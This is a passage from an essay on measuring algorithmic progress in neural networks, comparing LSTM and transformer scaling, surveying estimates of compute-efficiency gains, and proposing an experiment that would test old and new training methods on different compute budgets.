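The combined savings were smaller than the product of the separate ones. When the researchers put four older components back into the transformer together, the individual results predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was 1.33-fold. For the whole path from an LSTM to a modern transformer, multiplying the separate savings gave a 21.7-fold saving, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold. The researchers compared this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than in the original because the other parts don't fit it. Multiplying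 the results of separate component tests on AlexNet and its relatives could exaggerate progress in the same way.

They then trained networks of many sizes to see how accuracy improved with compute. Part of a language model's error is unavoidable because text is not fully predictable. The rest fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is training compute. The compute an LSTM needs, divided by the compute a transformer needs for the same result, therefore grows as

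C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28

where C is now the LSTM's compute. Every tenfold increase multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 1.9. A hundredfold increase multiplies it by 3.6, which is why the gap widened from 7.9 times at the looser standard of accuracy to 29 times at the stricter one. The older and newer transformers had almost the same exponent, so the improvements between them were worth about as much at any size.

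Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly what a notable model took to train in 2023, the total compute saving from better algorithms since the LSTM was about 3,360-fold. The change from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger network and more text contributed 3.7. Both changes matter more at large scale, and together they account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. At a budget of 10^16 FLOP, the total saving might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law gives in ten years.

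The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the model used for comparison. If transformers of the latest type keep the same design and only grow larger, their efficiency relative to an LSTM still rises by 63% each year, but their efficiency relative to an ordinary modern transformer doesn't rise at all. Estimating algorithmic progress with a formula based on the date could therefore count the growing benefit of one old invention as a steady stream of new ones.

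The extrapolation is long, since the largest networks in these experiments had only 29 million weights. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% moves the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledged that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better. But the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in all the variations they tried, so that conclusion is much firmer than the total.

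### Replies and newer estimates

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a reply from the research organization Forethought, used an earlier version of these figures to estimate that the compute needed for a given result halved about every seven months while compute budgets grew, and about every 13 months with the budget fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Most of the progress at the fixed budget still came from the transformer. Forethought also argued that Gundlach and colleagues had understated their case by counting mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, as a fixed twofold saving. Other studies found savings of 7-fold and 20-fold that grew with compute.

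*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines several estimates and puts the part of progress in language models that doesn't depend on scale at about 9% a year. It gives Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for ImageNet as 2.5-fold a year. The two figures measure different kinds of progress, on different tasks.

Estimates of the overall rate for recent models vary widely. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, give a threefold saving a year for language models but do not rule out anything from twofold to sixfold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the effects of compute and algorithms, which improve together. They measured the effect of compute within families of models that shared a training recipe, then attributed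 the remaining improvement to algorithms. Their central estimate was sixfold a year, but results for the three families ranged from 1-fold to 50-fold, and they had too little data to test whether the rate depends on scale.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three published estimates with halving times of six to eight months and argues that they describe different things. Two concern the cost of training a model and the third concerns the cost of running one, so their agreement can be misleading.

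Better data may also explain part of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, paired old and new model designs with old and new text collections, spanning 2019 to 2025. On what they called a naive reading of their results, most of the improvement came from collecting and filtering text better. Their experiment resembles Karpathy's, with the useful difference that the newer data was better as well as more plentiful.

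### Carrying the estimates back to the 1990s

The ImageNet series starts in 2012, so its rates are a poor guide to earlier years. If better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given result every 16 months from 1989 to 2012, they would have cut it 160,000-fold. Halving it every nine months would have cut it 1.7-billion-fold. The measured savings from AlexNet's individual components are far below both figures. Rectified linear units, for example, made training on small photographs six times as fast.

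Some of the algorithmic changes may not be equivalent to any amount of extra computing power. Without dropout, a network much like AlexNet was less accurate than its rivals, and nobody knows whether any amount of extra training would have closed the gap. An ordinary recurrent network may never learn to remember information across a hundred steps. If an old method stops improving before it reaches the required standard, the new one saves an effectively infinite amount of computing, and giving compute a percentage of the credit means very little.

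Scale dependence matters more for this history than any of the annual rates. If the fitted curves for the LSTM and the transformer are extrapolated to less compute, they cross at roughly 10^13 FLOP, about four times the compute that trained LeNet-5, and below that point the transformer would be the worse design. This figure is very rough, because it lies a thousand times below the smallest runs in the fit. But it suggests that someone who invented the transformer in 1998 and tried it on a workstation might have seen no reason to keep it. Karpathy's miniature transformer, which lost to the convolutional network of 1989, also supports this.

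This is good evidence for the discovery reading. Forethought argues, conversely, that on 2026 machines even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM. Researchers with more compute need less skill to recognize a good idea of this kind.

Other improvements help less as data and compute grow. Karpathy's new methods cut the error by 2.50 percentage points with 7,291 training digits but by only 1.49 points with 50,000, probably because dropout and shifted images help most when labels are scarce. Researchers in the 1990s were well placed to find improvements like these, and they did use shifted and deformed images. A lack of compute would therefore have kept them from finding some good ideas but not others.

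### Why there is no single correct split

Suppose a network's ability is its compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithm. If compute rises from 1 to 100 and quality from 1 to 10, ability rises from 1 to 1,000. Compute adds 99 if it rises first and 990 if it rises second. Measuring the gains on a logarithmic scale removes this difference, because compute contributes two of the three tenfold increases in either order. This works only if a better algorithm multiplies the value of compute by the same factor at every scale, and the transformer's factor changed with scale.

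*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. In a simple version, ability equals the smaller of two numbers, one for compute and one for algorithm quality. If both rise from 1 to 10, ability also rises from 1 to 10, but removing either increase would undo the whole gain, so each could be credited with all of it. The Shapley value gives each half the credit, which is fair but would not help a researcher in 1990 decide what to do next.

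### An experiment that would help

In other fields, researchers have run old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. Erdil and Besiroglu describe one such study, by Thorsten Koch and colleagues, which covered about 20 years of mathematical optimization. Hardware became about 20 times faster, while algorithms improved ninefold on one class of problems and about fiftyfold on a harder one. They also cite an analysis of computer chess, Moravec's best example, in which hardware mattered about twice as much as software.

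Nobody seems to have published a full version of this experiment for the neural networks of the 1990s. It would use photographs, and would test the training methods of 1998 and of 2012 with both 60,000 and 1.2 million labelled images. For each of these four combinations, the experimenters would train networks at every factor of ten from 10^12 FLOP, a little less than LeNet-5 took, to 10^18, about twice what AlexNet took. They would have to choose the best network size for each budget, because one benefit of more compute is that it allows a larger network, and tune the old and new methods with equal effort. With 20 trials for each of the 28 cases (four combinations at seven budgets), the experiment would take about ten days on one processor that sustained 10^14 FLOP per second.

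If the methods of 1998 came close to AlexNet with 10^18 FLOP and only 60,000 images, that would be strong evidence for the sufficiency reading. If they did so only with 1.2 million images, compute and data together would have been enough. Adding today's methods as a third set would test the necessity reading, and good results on photographs at 10^13 FLOP would be evidence against it. The curves would be more useful than any percentages calculated from them, because they would show how much compute each method needs before it outperforms the others.

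Training runs can't show how long people would have taken to find the better methods. Hernandez and Brown mention an experiment that might, in which capable physicists and mathematicians who don't know modern machine learning work on its problems without access to modern results. They judged it very expensive. Testing the discovery reading would require two such groups, one limited to 1990s computers.
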